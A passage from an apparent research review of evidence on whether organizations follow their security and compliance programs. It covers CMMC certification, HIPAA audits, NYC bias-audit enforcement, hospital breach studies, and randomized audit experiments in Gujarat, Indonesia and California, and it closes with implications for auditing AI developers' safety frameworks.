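Two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team started this case, so it too arose from suspicion. The government did not announce a corrected score to compare with the 98. If the allegation is true, the problem was which computers the score covered. Someone who checked the arithmetic, or even the 110 answers, might have agreed with the 98. To find the problem, they would have had to ask which computers held the defense data and whether the score covered them.

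### The move to outside certification

The Defense Department concluded that self-attestation did not give it enough assurance. In 2019 it established the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program to verify that contractors meet requirements they had already accepted in their contracts. At Level 2, which covers the 110 requirements, a contractor either assesses itself or has an authorized outside firm assess it.

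The first phase of the program lets the department require self-assessments. The second would have required outside assessments for many contractors from November 10, 2026 (Alspach, *CMMC*, 2026). In July 2026 the department suspended the second phase and gave a task force 60 days to recommend reforms. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites government research suggesting that the requirement would drive many businesses out of defense work, and an estimated cost to small businesses of more than $7 billion. Officials said the pause was meant to reduce bureaucracy and keep companies in the industry, not to weaken security.

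The suspension was still in force on August 31, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). The security requirements still apply, but for many contractors the department is again relying on self-reported scores, in which it has low confidence.

Despite the pause in Phase 2, most respondents to a survey by the security company Redspin were still working toward Level 2 certification or already had it (MeriTalk, *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). In surveys by two other vendors, contractors' confidence was rising faster than their ability to prove compliance (Kovacs, 2026, *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*). These surveys are weak evidence because contractors reported both their confidence and their proof themselves.

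There appears to be no published pass rate for the outside assessments. Even a published rate would be hard to interpret while certification is optional, because the best-prepared companies have the most reason to apply early. A company can also spend months fixing its systems before the assessors arrive, in which case a pass would show little about whether the score it filed a year earlier was accurate. It would be more informative to compare each contractor's last self-score with the state of its systems before those repairs.

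### What assessors report about their work

Outside assessors may not agree with one another either. *The Need for Standardized Evidence Sampling in CMMC Assessments* (Therrien and Hastings, 2026) reports a survey of 17 certified assessors. Twelve said their firm gave them no method for deciding how much evidence to sample, and only two said they followed a statistical model.

The survey asked assessors what share of accounts or systems they would examine at an organization with 200 users that claimed to meet every access requirement. Answers ranged from 1–3% to 95–100%, and several assessors suggested 10–20%. Some declined to name a percentage and said they would instead cover each type of user, system and location.

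These choices could determine whether a company passes. If 10 of the 200 accounts break the rules, an assessor who draws four at random has a 19% chance of seeing at least one of them. The chance rises to 81% with 30 accounts and to nearly 100% with 190. The difference between a self-reported score and a verified one therefore depends partly on the assessor.

The 17 assessors were volunteers who described what they would do in a hypothetical case, which may differ from what they do on the job. Eleven of them did not attribute problems in assessments to unclear or inconsistent sampling. Most favored some common guidance but opposed fixed percentages.

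CMMC assessors may not advise the companies they assess. *Assessor Experiences in CMMC Level 2 Certification Assessments* (Heuchert and Hastings, 2026) reports interviews with two lead assessors, both of whom supported this rule. One compared self-assessment to students marking their own work, and said even an objective person would grade themselves more generously than an outsider would. The other, who had done more than 80 assessments against the same standard, said clients had asked him for advice in at least half of his assessments. He thought companies almost needed months of consulting to get ready, but feared that allowing assessors to provide it would turn certification into "pay-to-play." Two interviews cannot show what assessors in general think, but these suggest that many companies reach the assessment still unsure how to meet the requirements, which would mean they lack the ability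 to comply more than the will.

### A random sample of health care organizations

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires US health care organizations to protect patients' records. In 2016 and 2017, the health department's Office for Civil Rights audited 166 providers, insurers and clearinghouses, along with 41 "business associates," companies such as billing services that handle records for them. The office sorted providers, insurers and clearinghouses by characteristics such as type, size and location, then selected organizations at random. It drew the business associates at random from lists those organizations supplied.

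This makes the audits much better evidence about ordinary organizations than the defense cases are. The office also checked whether the organizations it selected were already under investigation, so the sample does not overrepresent suspects.

The auditors randomly assigned 103 of the 166 organizations to a review of privacy and breach notices and the other 63 to a review of security. They rated each organization from 1 to 5 on each duty. The table shows the share that earned a 1 or a 2, meaning they met or largely met the duty, according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020). The percentages include a few organizations to which a duty did not apply.

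| Duty | Organizations reviewed | Met or largely met |
|---|---|---|
| Post the privacy notice on the website | 103 | 73% |
| Notify patients of a breach on time | 103 | 71% |
| Include the required content in the privacy notice | 103 | 35% |
| Include the required content in breach notices | 103 | 28% |
| Analyze risks to electronic patient data | 63 | 14% |
| Give patients access to their records | 103 | 11% |
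| Reduce the identified risks | 63 | 6% |

A risk analysis identifies all the electronic patient data an organization holds and what could go wrong with it. Only 9 of the 63 organizations had an adequate one, and none earned the top rating. The share was similar among business associates, at 7 of 41. Treating the 63 as a simple random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 25% for the share of organizations with an adequate analysis.

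Some organizations submitted generic policy manuals with no sign that anyone had adapted or used them. Others sent irrelevant files, including a description of a patient's prescription coverage. Many had hired outside companies to manage or perform the analysis, and those companies often failed to meet the requirements too.

Lack of capacity may explain these results better than the theory that organizations adopt rules for appearance, because posting a notice takes less skill than analyzing every risk to a hospital's data. The appearance theory does fit the fact that the two duties most organizations met are easy for outsiders to check, since anyone can look for a notice on a website or see the date on a breach letter. But patients can also read the contents of the notice and the letter, and most organizations failed on those.

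The 14% could be too low or too high as a measure of practice. Organizations had ten business days to send their documents. Of the 56 organizations and business associates that responded to draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misunderstood the law or the request, and had sent too little or nothing. Some of them may have done an analysis they failed to document. On the other hand, the auditors read documents without testing any systems, so an organization with good paperwork could have earned a passing rating without doing much work.

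These figures don't show the typical gap between self-reported and verified scores, because the organizations had not scored themselves beforehand. The audits measure how many complied, not how many wrongly believed or claimed that they did. Some had prepared a risk analysis for another federal program, which covers only data in certified electronic record systems. Such an organization could truthfully report to that program that it had analyzed its risks and still fail under HIPAA, which covers all the electronic patient data it holds.

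The 14% also does not describe compliance with HIPAA as a whole. The Office for Civil Rights chose the audited duties partly because earlier audits and investigations had found problems with them. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* criticized the audits as too narrow because they covered 8 of 180 requirements, only two of them about security. According to HIPAA Journal, the office conducted no audits after 2017 until December 2024. In the deterrence model, the chance *a* that a given organization would be audited was therefore zero for about seven years, although the office could still investigate complaints.

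### Two reviews of the same hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools to screen people for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools every year. The audit checks whether a tool selects people of different sexes, races or ethnicities at different rates. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

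The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The New York State Comptroller's office, which audits government agencies, reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations. It reported this in December 2025 and called the city's enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

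Both offices looked at the same companies, so their results probably differed because of how they looked. According to the Comptroller, city staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting.

If all 17 were real violations and included the one the city found, the city detected about 6% of them, which would be a very low value for *d* in the deterrence model. But the 17 are only potential violations, and several could belong to one company, so they do not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The Comptroller's staff were also examining the city agency, so they had a reason to look for violations it had missed.

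*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the agency said it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The agency agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full but declined to investigate all the potential violations, so the true number will remain unknown unless someone investigates them.

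The lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. A hotline worker told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

The agency took the 32 companies from lists by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union of companies that had already published bias audits. It did not choose them at random or because it suspected them of breaking the law. Gerchick et al. (2025) could find audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some of the rest may not use tools that the law covers, while others may be ignoring it. The comparison therefore shows how much a cursory review missed among employers that had published an audit. It can't be used to estimate how many employers break the law, because the sample excluded those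 that never published one.

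## Statistical studies of which organizations follow their programs

Large samples avoid the main weakness of enforcement cases, because they also include organizations where nothing went wrong. But researchers who study security in large samples can rarely see whether staff carried out the controls. Most use reported data breaches as a stand-in for poor practice, which leaves out breaches that went unnoticed.

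### Sorting hospitals by their breach records

Angst, Block and colleagues, in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), tried to separate US hospitals that adopt IT practices in earnest ("substantive" adopters) from those that adopt them for show ("symbolic" adopters). Their data cover about 80% of US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, with 3,998 hospitals in the first year and 5,882 in the last. For each hospital, they counted how many of ten security technologies, such as firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection, were in service. They call this count "IT security investment," although it doesn't measure spending or whether anyone uses the tools properly. They also found 938 breaches, most of them on a public list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse.

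None of these data show whether a hospital follows its own rules, so the researchers inferred this with a growth mixture model, a statistical method for finding hidden groups whose members change in similar ways over time. Nagin had earlier used a similar method to sort young men into groups with few, some, or many criminal convictions.

For each hospital, the model uses nine yes-or-no entries, one per year, showing whether the hospital reported a breach. It assumes that the hospitals come from two groups, and that each group's chance of a breach starts at some level and then rises or falls at some rate. Fitting the model means finding the pair of curves that best matches all the hospitals' entries. The model then gives each hospital a probability of belonging to each group. For example, a hospital with breaches in 2010, 2012 and 2013 fits a rising curve better than a flat one.

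One curve rose steeply, while the other stayed fairly flat. The researchers had expected security to deteriorate at symbolic adopters, so they gave that name to the group with the rising curve. They then tested whether seven traits predicted which group a hospital was in. The table converts their coefficients into odds, holding the other traits equal.

| Trait | Odds of being in the symbolic group | Why the researchers expected a link |
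|---|---|---|
| For-profit | About 83 times as high | Owners want quick returns |
| Faith-based | About twice as high | The hospital's mission comes before IT |
| Twice as old | 45% higher | Habits and systems date from the age of paper |
| Twice as many beds | 28% lower | Large hospitals have more money and face more scrutiny |
| One more hospital in its health system | 2% lower | Large systems have more money and face more scrutiny |
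| One more point on an index of rare technologies | 7% lower | Early adopters want the technical benefits |
| Teaching hospital | 85% lower | Teaching comes before IT, so they expected higher odds |

Six of the seven traits had the association the researchers had predicted. The exception was being a teaching hospital, and the researchers explained afterwards that training doctors and doing research require good systems. The estimate for for-profit hospitals is very imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 1,100 for the odds ratio.

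Several of these traits are as consistent with a lack of capacity as with adopting security measures for show. A small, old hospital in a small system may want to secure its computers but lack the staff to do it.

### More security tools, more reported breaches

Angst and colleagues found that hospitals with more security tools had more breaches, not fewer as they had expected. Their model assumes that the effect changes steadily from year to year. On that assumption, the published coefficients imply that one more tool in the substantive group went with 46% higher odds of a reported breach in 2005 and about 70% higher odds in 2013. In the symbolic group, an extra tool made no clear difference in 2005 but went with about 40% higher odds by 2013.

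According to the article's introduction, security investments prevent breaches only at substantive adopters. The results don't support this, because having more tools wasn't associated with significantly fewer breaches in either group. The association between tools and breaches grew faster in the symbolic group, but judging by the standard errors, chance could easily explain the difference in growth.

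The groups differed much more in their overall chance of a breach. For hospitals with an average number of tools, the groups' predicted chances in 2005 differed by 0.3 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. From 2006 on, the symbolic group had the higher predicted chance, by 1.5 points in 2006, 13.9 in 2010 and 37.8 in 2013.

Press summaries from the researchers' own universities include claims that the article does not support. The University of Alberta quoted Block as saying that symbolic adopters have fewer breaches than serious ones "but only in the short term." The article shows no such early advantage, and its 2005 data include only nine breaches, too few to establish one. Notre Dame's summary, *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows* (Roddel, 2018), correctly reports the main finding about tools, but it also quotes Angst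 as saying that "only certain types of hospitals" seem to benefit from having more of them. The article's tables do not identify any type that did.

### What the two groups can tell us

The model used breach records to form the groups, so one group was almost certain to have more breaches, and that difference is not evidence that symbolic adoption causes breaches. The link between the groups and hospitals' traits is more informative because the traits were not used to form the groups. But it shows only that certain kinds of hospital had worsening breach records. "Symbolic" is the researchers' explanation for those records, and nobody visited the hospitals to check it.

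The symbolic group must also be small. Only 121 of the 5,882 hospitals had a breach in 2013. If hospitals in the symbolic group had at least a 38% chance of a breach that year, and the model's predictions roughly match the total, the group can contain at most about 320 hospitals, or 5%. Meyer and Rowan's theory suggests that ceremonial adoption would be far more common.

The way the researchers counted breaches is also a problem. When a health system had a breach, they recorded one for every hospital in it, so one incident at a chain of 50 hospitals counts 50 times. Their justification is that more than 77% of the hospitals used an electronic index of patients that spans their whole system. The rule may help explain why the yearly totals jump from 9 to 202 and then fall to 37. With this rule, the researchers counted 515 hospitals with at least one breach from 2005 to 2010, while an earlier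 study of the same databases counted 234 without it.

Hospitals in the same chain usually share an owner as well as these duplicated breaches, so a few incidents at for-profit chains could account for much of the link between for-profit ownership and symbolic adoption. The result for system size is harder to dismiss, because the counting rule should make large systems look worse, but the study found that they looked better.

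### Why better security can look worse

The number of reported breaches depends on three things:

reported breaches = actual breaches × share noticed × share disclosed

Suppose 1,000 hospitals with weak programs suffer 100 breaches and notice 10% of them, while 1,000 hospitals with strong programs suffer 50 and notice 30%. If both groups report every breach they notice, the weak group reports 10 and the strong group reports 15. The strong programs halved the number of breaches, but a researcher who sees only the reports would conclude that they increased it.

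The 10% in this example matches an estimate, cited by Angst and colleagues, that organizations discover only one breach in ten. One of the ten tools they counted is intrusion detection, which is meant to notice break-ins, so we should expect some positive link between tools and reported breaches even if the tools work. The researchers also suggest that advertising new security may attract hackers who want to boast of beating it, and that hospitals that buy many tools may have more data worth stealing.

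They also checked whether breaches were causing hospitals to buy tools, by comparing tools in one year with breaches in later years and the reverse. The results barely changed, which makes it less likely that hospitals were simply buying tools in reaction to breaches. The check does not address the possibility that the tools led hospitals to detect more breaches, because a system bought in 2008 will still be finding intruders in 2009.

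A federal program paid US hospitals to adopt electronic health records, and hospitals attested that they had met its standards, which included protecting patients' data. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) compared three kinds of breach at hospitals that attested and similar ones that had not. Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders at first but did not continue to improve the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose and later fell. Attesting was not linked to malicious breaches by insiders. The early rise in accidental breaches may mean that staff were making mistakes with unfamiliar systems, or that they had become better at noticing and reporting mistakes.

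*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), an earlier study of 243 hospitals, compared breaches with how compliant the hospitals considered themselves. Among hospitals with mature security operations, a breach lowered perceived compliance, but higher perceived compliance did not lead to fewer breaches. These hospitals may have followed rules that did little for security, a means-ends gap. They may also have overrated their compliance.

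Researchers could avoid most of the detection problem by measuring every organization's practice the same way, for example by scanning all hospitals' internet-facing servers for missing patches. The health department's random audits came close, but they reviewed security at only 63 providers, insurers and clearinghouses, too few to compare many traits at once.

### Executives and board committees

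The 35% figure that the FTC cited in support of its 2019 orders comes from Kwon, Rees Ulmer and Wang's *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches* (2013). They studied the years 2003 to 2008 and found that companies with an IT executive on the top management team were less likely to report a breach.

In an early version of the research, *Information Risk Management and IT Executives' Structural Status* (2010), Kwon, Rees and Wang collected 232 breaches at public companies from news reports. They estimated a coefficient of −0.366 (standard error 0.215), which corresponds to 31% lower odds of a breach. The 95% confidence interval runs from 55% lower to 6% higher, so the data were also compatible with no effect. The published estimate may be more precise.

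The same early version also has a result that depends less on hackers and journalists. US public companies must report serious weaknesses in their controls over financial reporting, including IT controls. Companies with an IT executive at the top had about half the odds of reporting an IT weakness, and here the confidence interval excludes zero effect. Reported weaknesses are a closer measure of actual practice than breaches are, although someone still has to find a weakness before the company can report it.

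Neither result shows that promoting an IT executive improves security, since companies choose whom to promote. A company that takes technology seriously may both put its IT chief in the top team and spend more on security. Company size could also explain the link. Large companies attract more attackers and news coverage, and their IT chiefs may find it harder to reach the top team. Companies with an IT executive at the top would then have fewer reported breaches even if the executive did nothing. The early version lists companies' financial performance and their industry's use of IT as controls, but not size.

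*The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, which covers 2005 to 2017, found fewer breaches at companies whose chief executive had IT expertise.

The evidence on board technology committees is harder to interpret. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2018) examined breaches reported from 2005 to 2014. Companies with such a committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year. Young committees and breaches by outsiders accounted for most of this difference, and breaches became less likely as a committee grew more established. When the FTC cited this research to support its new orders, it quoted the finding about established committees but left out the one about committees in general.

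The pattern has at least three possible explanations. A new committee may ask questions that uncover undetected breaches. A board may create a committee because the company has just had a breach or expects one. Or committees may take years to improve security. Comparing companies with young and old committees cannot show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers would need to follow companies from before they set up a committee, along with similar companies that never did.

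### Pressure from outside

Some of the better evidence on whether organizations do what they promise comes from air pollution regulation. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their commitments to regulate themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely to if they had a poor compliance record.

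Detection bias probably does not explain the result for close monitoring. Inspectors who visit more often have more chances to record violations, which should make closely watched facilities look worse. In the deterrence model, close monitoring raises *a*, the chance of a check, so the model also predicts this result.

They also found that facilities were more likely to keep commitments made without an explicit threat of sanctions, which fits the model less well. This may be because a company that makes a promise to escape a penalty has what it wanted as soon as it promises, or because regulators threaten companies they have reason to distrust. A company signs a consent order under threat but then faces years of monitoring, and these findings do not show whether the threat or the monitoring matters more.

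Research on hospitals gives some support to the result on monitoring. Angst and colleagues cite a working paper in which Levin found that hospitals were more likely to carry out quality management programs in earnest if an accreditation body inspected them and enforced its rules.

Customers can also press companies to follow their programs. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, found that companies in China certified under ISO management standards differed in how fully they complied, depending on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties the companies expected from them. If the same is true of security, a customer who accepts a SOC 2 report without reading it gives the supplier little reason to do what the report describes.

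Public attention also affects how companies respond to a breach. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) compared companies' job advertisements before and after a breach with those of companies that had not had one. A breach made companies about two percentage points more likely to advertise for security staff, and increased the likelihood of advertising for lawyers or public relations staff by about the same amount. Where news coverage and online searches rose sharply, hiring shifted toward security. Breaches of paper records and other physical data had no such effect on security hiring, which suggests that the companies were responding to the digital breach itself.

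Bana and colleagues treat security hiring as substantive and other hiring as symbolic. This is too simple, because a company may need a lawyer to notify victims properly, and a new security analyst may never get the authority to fix anything. A job advertisement also shows only that a company intended to hire. Much of the new demand was for people who detect and analyze threats, so these companies may later report more breaches because they have become better at finding them.

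### How well the evidence supports each predictor

The ratings in the table depend on how closely a study measured practice and whether other studies agree. No predictor is rated "strong," because none of the studies assigned executives, committees or inspections at random.

| Predictor | What researchers found | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Close monitoring by regulators | More commitments kept (Short and Toffel); similar result for hospital inspections | Moderate; two fields agree, but neither is security |
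| Poor compliance record | Fewer commitments kept (Short and Toffel) | Moderate; one large study outside security |
| Monitoring by customers | Fuller compliance with a certified standard (Christmann and Taylor) | Moderate to weak; one study outside security |
| Commitment made without a threat | More commitments kept (Short and Toffel) | Moderate to weak; regulators may threaten worse companies |
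| Public attention after a breach | Hiring shifts toward security staff (Bana and colleagues) | Moderate for hiring; untested for practice |
| IT executive in top management | About 35% fewer reported breaches (Kwon and colleagues); similar result for chief executives with IT expertise | Weak to moderate; consistent direction, but companies choose their executives |
| Board technology committee | More reported breaches at first, fewer as it matures (Higgs and colleagues) | Mixed; detection could explain the early rise |
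| Hospital's own claim of compliance | Effects vary by type of breach and over time (Kwon and Johnson); no effect at mature hospitals (Kwon and Johnson) | Mixed |
| Hospital's size, age, ownership and mission | Small, old, for-profit and faith-based hospitals more often in the group with worsening breach records (Angst and colleagues) | Weak; one study, with practice inferred from breaches |
| Number of security tools | More reported breaches (Angst and colleagues) | Weak; tools also help find breaches |

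## Experiments with auditors and inspections

None of the studies in the previous section could fully separate the effect of a check from the reasons an organization received it. In a few fields outside security, researchers or regulators have randomly chosen which organizations would face a stricter check. Those organizations and the rest should then be otherwise similar, so a later difference between them probably comes from the stricter check.

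### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must have an auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. The written rules are strict. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years and can ban auditors who file false reports, and a factory that files no report can lose its water and electricity. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, would have cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

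Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

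1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

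Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took repeat measurements at a sample of plants still under the old rules. At these plants, the auditors' reports bunched just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors put 73% of the plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of the plants as over the limit, while the engineers found 59%.

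The engineers' readings did not bunch just under the limit. They would have if the bunching in the auditors' readings had come from factories saving money by cleaning their smoke just enough to comply. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Apparently it was cheaper for auditors to write down a number just under the limit than to measure a low one. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

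The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when working under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones, and a regulator that only screened auditors more carefully might have achieved little.

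About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new rules, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. This result is less certain than the one about false reports. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.4, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

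The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator's penalties help explain why those plants cut their pollution. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power less than 10% of the time when its inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, but more than 70% of the time when they found one at more than ten times the limit. In the deterrence model, honest auditing raised *d*, the chance of detecting a violation, for every plant, but only the worst polluters faced a large *L*.

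### Which of the four changes mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, and their sample was too small to test each one separately. They also had reason to think that each change would do little without the others:

| Change | How it should help | Why it might fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A plant can't shop for a lenient auditor | The auditor still skips measurements if the fee doesn't cover them |
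| Fixed fee from a pool | Pay covers the work and does not depend on the result | The auditor can keep the money and skip the work, or take a side payment |
| Repeat measurements | Someone may catch a false reading | A reputation for leniency still wins business if plants choose their auditors |
| Bonus for accuracy | Honest measurement pays better | Nobody can judge accuracy without repeat measurements |

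There is some evidence about individual parts of the new rules. Reported pollution at plants under these rules had been falling but jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. But the bonus began at all these plants at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules once they learned that engineers might check their work there too.

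Gujarat's regulator revised its audit scheme in January 2015 to include random assignment, set fees and repeat checks, according to 3ie, an organization that helped fund the Gujarat experiment. India's national audit rules, issued on August 29, 2025, also assign auditors at random and exclude those with ties to the company, as Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* explains. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the national system will also need pooled fees and repeat audits. Because the Gujarat experiment tested these measures as a package, it cannot show how much random assignment achieves without the other two.

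Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They caution that the experiment lasted only two years, and that over a longer period the engineers might begin to collude with the auditors they were checking.

### More inspections by the same regulator

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also tested whether the regulator could reduce pollution by sending its own inspectors more often. They doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and sent the extra inspectors at random. These plants complied only slightly more than the others.

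The researchers think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chooses where to go, it visits half the plants less than once a year, while those it expects to be dirtiest may get ten visits. In simulations based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues found that visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, so better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

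One experiment changed private auditors' incentives and the other changed government inspectors' schedules, so together they don't cleanly compare better checks with more frequent ones. They do show that random selection works better for some decisions than for others. Assigning auditors at random stops a factory from choosing a lenient one, but choosing factories at random sends many inspectors to ones with few problems to fix or little reason to fear a penalty. Random selection is still the best way to learn how common violations are, as in the health department's HIPAA audits.

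### Audits of village roads

In Indonesia, village officials who receive government money to surface a dirt road must report what they spent. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared these reports with the roads themselves in 608 villages. Engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyed suppliers and workers about prices and wages. Olken also built four short test roads to learn how much material normally disappears during honest construction. After allowing for these losses, the study counted any difference between the reported and estimated cost as missing money.

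Before construction began, officials in 283 randomly chosen villages learned that the government's audit agency would definitely audit them. Elsewhere the chance was about 4%. About 28% of the spending on roads was missing in villages without the guaranteed audit, compared with 19% in villages with it. Olken estimates the reduction at about eight percentage points using several methods. Villages audited both during and after construction did no better than villages audited only afterwards. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors demanded.

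Almost a fifth of the money was missing even where an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural. Half the villages had not kept their expense ledger properly, and 38% had not followed the purchasing rules. A missing receipt is suspicious but doesn't prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. Raising *a*, the chance of a check, to its maximum could therefore have only a limited effect.

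The cheating was also concentrated where it was hard to detect. Officials accurately reported prices, which anyone can check with a supplier, but overstated the quantities of materials, which were buried in the road. The auditors did not examine who got the construction jobs, and relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages. Olken found suggestive evidence that this was favoritism, though officials may also have hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work. Both patterns fit Power's concern that organizations improve the parts of their work that auditors examine and neglect the rest.

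Olken also tested whether villagers could monitor the officials. Some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and others received both invitations and anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the total amount missing did not measurably fall. The invitations did reduce missing wages, probably because workers came to the meetings to claim their own pay. The comment forms reduced missing spending only where schools handed them out, which kept village leaders from steering the forms to their supporters. A company's anonymous hotline may have a similar weakness if the managers who run it could be embarrassed by the reports.

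### Random safety inspections in California

Safety regulators usually inspect workplaces where they expect danger. One US federal program targets workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. Inspected workplaces can therefore have more injuries than others even if inspections prevent many. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that adjusting statistically for such differences can still give very inaccurate results.

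California's safety regulator also inspects some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told Congress. The researchers found no sign that inspections hurt jobs, sales or companies' survival.

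According to HealthDay's *Workplace Inspections Reduce Job Injuries and Related Costs*, the injury figures came from the workers' compensation system, so the inspectors did not produce the data used to judge their work. This avoids much of the detection problem in the hospital studies, though an inspection could still change how readily workers file claims.

It isn't clear why random inspections worked in California but had little effect in Gujarat. Perhaps California's inspectors pointed out hazards that employers hadn't noticed and could fix cheaply, while Gujarat's factories already knew they were polluting and would have had to pay to stop. If so, random checks should help most with unintentional lapses, such as a forgotten server. But the two places also differ in their industries and penalties, and these studies cannot show which difference explains the results.

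### Applying the results to security and AI

None of these experiments involved computer security or AI. The finding most likely to apply to them is that what auditors report depends on who chooses and pays them and whether anyone repeats their work. Companies under FTC orders and most companies that buy a SOC 2 report choose and pay their own assessors, as Gujarat's factories did. The 80% fall in false reports is much less likely to recur, because it depended on how bad the old system was and how easily someone could repeat the measurements.

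Smokestack emissions are usually similar a week later, and the gravel in a road stays there, so a second inspector can easily check the first one's findings. Some security controls are almost as easy to recheck. A second assessor can scan for unpatched servers or try to log in with a former employee's account, although a company that expects the visit can fix these problems the night before.

Other controls leave little to measure. If a manager signs a quarterly review of employees' access rights without reading the list, the form looks the same as it would after a real review. A checker could plant a known error, such as an account that should not exist, and see whether the manager removes it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal like this, in which an overseer secretly changes something and watches whether the monitor reports it. Rahaman and colleagues used the same idea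 to test payment-card scanners.

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to a repeat measurement is rerunning a test for dangerous capabilities on the same version of the model with the same tools. A discussion about whether to delay a release happens only once. Minutes can show that the meeting took place, but not whether the participants seriously considered a delay.

Gujarat's auditors also used standard procedures to measure pollutants against numerical limits, so two honest auditors should have reached similar results. Security assessors often have no such standard, and the CMMC assessors in the survey disagreed widely even about how many accounts to examine. Paying assessors to agree with a second assessor might reward them for guessing what the other would say. A bonus for accuracy therefore makes more sense when assessors check whether a server has a patch than when they judge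 whether a safety plan is adequate.

An experiment like Gujarat's is nearly impossible with so few leading AI developers. Suppose six of the twelve companies with published safety frameworks were randomly assigned to new audit rules, and three of the six under the old rules then filed false reports while none under the new rules did. This apparently complete success could be due to chance. If the rules made no difference and the same three companies would have filed false reports anyway, there would still be a one-in-11 chance that all three were assigned to the old rules.

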